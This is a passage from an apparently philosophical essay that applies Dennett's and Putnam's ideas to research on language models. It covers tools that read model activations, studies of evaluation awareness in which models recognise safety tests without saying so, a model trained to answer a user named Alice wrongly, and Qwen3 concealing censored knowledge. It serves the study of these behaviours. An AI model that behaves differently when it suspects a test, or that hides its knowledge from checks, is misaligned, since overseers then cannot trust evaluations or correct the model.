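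With the tool, they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. The tool uses one copy of the model to turn an activation into a passage of English and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The passage therefore works like a short message from which a receiver can recover the data, although the receiver here is a whole language model and may supply much of the content itself. Anthropic warns that the passages sometimes contain invented details, and looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims.

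### Whether a model knows that it is in a test

Developers especially want to know whether a model recognises a safety test, because it may behave better when it does. They usually count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which show that this count can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 11% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%.

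An interpretationist can say that Opus 4.6 is disposed to recognise tests when asked. This doesn't establish what it believed during the test, because it may not have considered whether it was being tested until the question came up. Researchers have therefore examined the model's internals.

Anthropic found passages suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of whether it would do something destructive, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned the suspicion in the second test. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. This difference makes it unlikely that the tool that produced the passages reports suspicion regardless of context, but it could still be responding to something else about the tests, such as their artificial style.

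The same doubt applies to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, in which Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to tell benchmark questions from real users' messages in six open models. At the best layer, the probe correctly ordered more than 70% of pairs of one benchmark question and one real message. However, the probe's score for a question was barely related to whether the model mentioned a test, and for most of the models the relation was no stronger than for a random direction in the activations. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make mentions of a test more common in the four models where they tried it. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses it to recognise tests.

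To check such methods, one needs to know whether the model recognised the test on each occasion. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using tools that were given no information about its meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median scores across four sets of prompts were 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of a tool related to the logit lens, and 0.63 for a language model that answers questions about activations. On one of the four sets, none of the three did clearly better than chance.

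The symbol's meaning is open to interpretation. The model used it on 99.7% of the questions in a standard multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of requests from a benchmark of harmful behaviour. It also tended to use the symbol on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where the original model had suspected somebody of testing its intentions. These results suggest that the model recognises exam questions rather than tests in general. But when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation, the model used the symbol on 94.3% of the harmful requests, and when they said it was not an evaluation, the model used it on less than 1% of prompts of any kind. The model seems to have a concept of evaluation but to apply it mainly to exams when not prompted.

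### Whether a wider test is still Dennett's

All these methods add to the original record of what the model said. Dennett's test allows new prompts, because it already covers what a system would do in other circumstances. New prompts can also separate knowledge from an intention to hide it. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model might want Alice to believe something false, or the name might simply trigger wrong answers, as danger makes an opossum play dead. Prompts that change what Alice already believes could help distinguish these explanations. But someone trying to elicit the model's knowledge needs to establish that it has the knowledge, and under either explanation it does if it reliably answers everyone else correctly.

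Further training changes the system, so strictly speaking, the behaviour we then observe belongs to a different model. Putnam imagines a similar case, in which a super-spartan converts to our way of life, starts to wince, and reports that his pains are no more intense than before. We would naturally conclude that he had been in pain all along. One method that made Qwen3 more truthful was training it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Those examples contained no facts about Falun Gong or Tiananmen, so the facts in the new answers must have come from the original model. This is good evidence that the model held the information, but the same training might bring out idle knowledge too. None of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried, including this one, removed all the falsehoods.

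Reading activations is a larger departure from Dennett. Putnam supposed that scientists might detect "V-waves" from human brains and find a fairly simple scheme for decoding them into English. If the same scheme also turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance would be a hopeless explanation, and we should accept that they were in pain. This is an argument from compression, because a short mapping makes sense of a great deal of data. The pattern is real by Dennett's standard, but it is a pattern in brain waves, and Dennett tied belief to patterns in behaviour. Developers who trust a model's activations over its behaviour when the two conflict are therefore using his idea of a real pattern without his test of belief.

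Putnam also saw how the new evidence could mislead. He imagined that scientists later discover "W-waves", which come only from the super-super-spartans and are just as easy to decode. From these, the scientists learn that the V-waves were a hoax and that nobody was in pain. He answered that we shouldn't assume there are further relevant facts without some reason to. This is sensible advice, but the tools that read language models are much less simple and well tested than his scheme for decoding V-waves.

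In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general doubt. The worry about advanced AI is that a system will do something catastrophic that it has never done before. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, then the stance's past success gives no reason to expect success in situations unlike any we have observed. Shah thought the case for AI risk needs something further, such as details of how the system works or an analysis of what its training tends to produce. In reply, jbkjr said we could require an interpretation to hold in new situations too, and that such an interpretation would probably have to mirror the causes of the behaviour. Shah agreed.

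A model that hides its knowledge whenever we can check leaves the same record as an ignorant one. Facts about its training can help by making concealment more or less surprising. Someone who knows that Qwen3's developers trained it to censor certain topics can use a code in which "it knows and conceals" takes perhaps 5 extra bits instead of 20. A single slip, worth 9.8 bits, then more than offsets those 5 bits.
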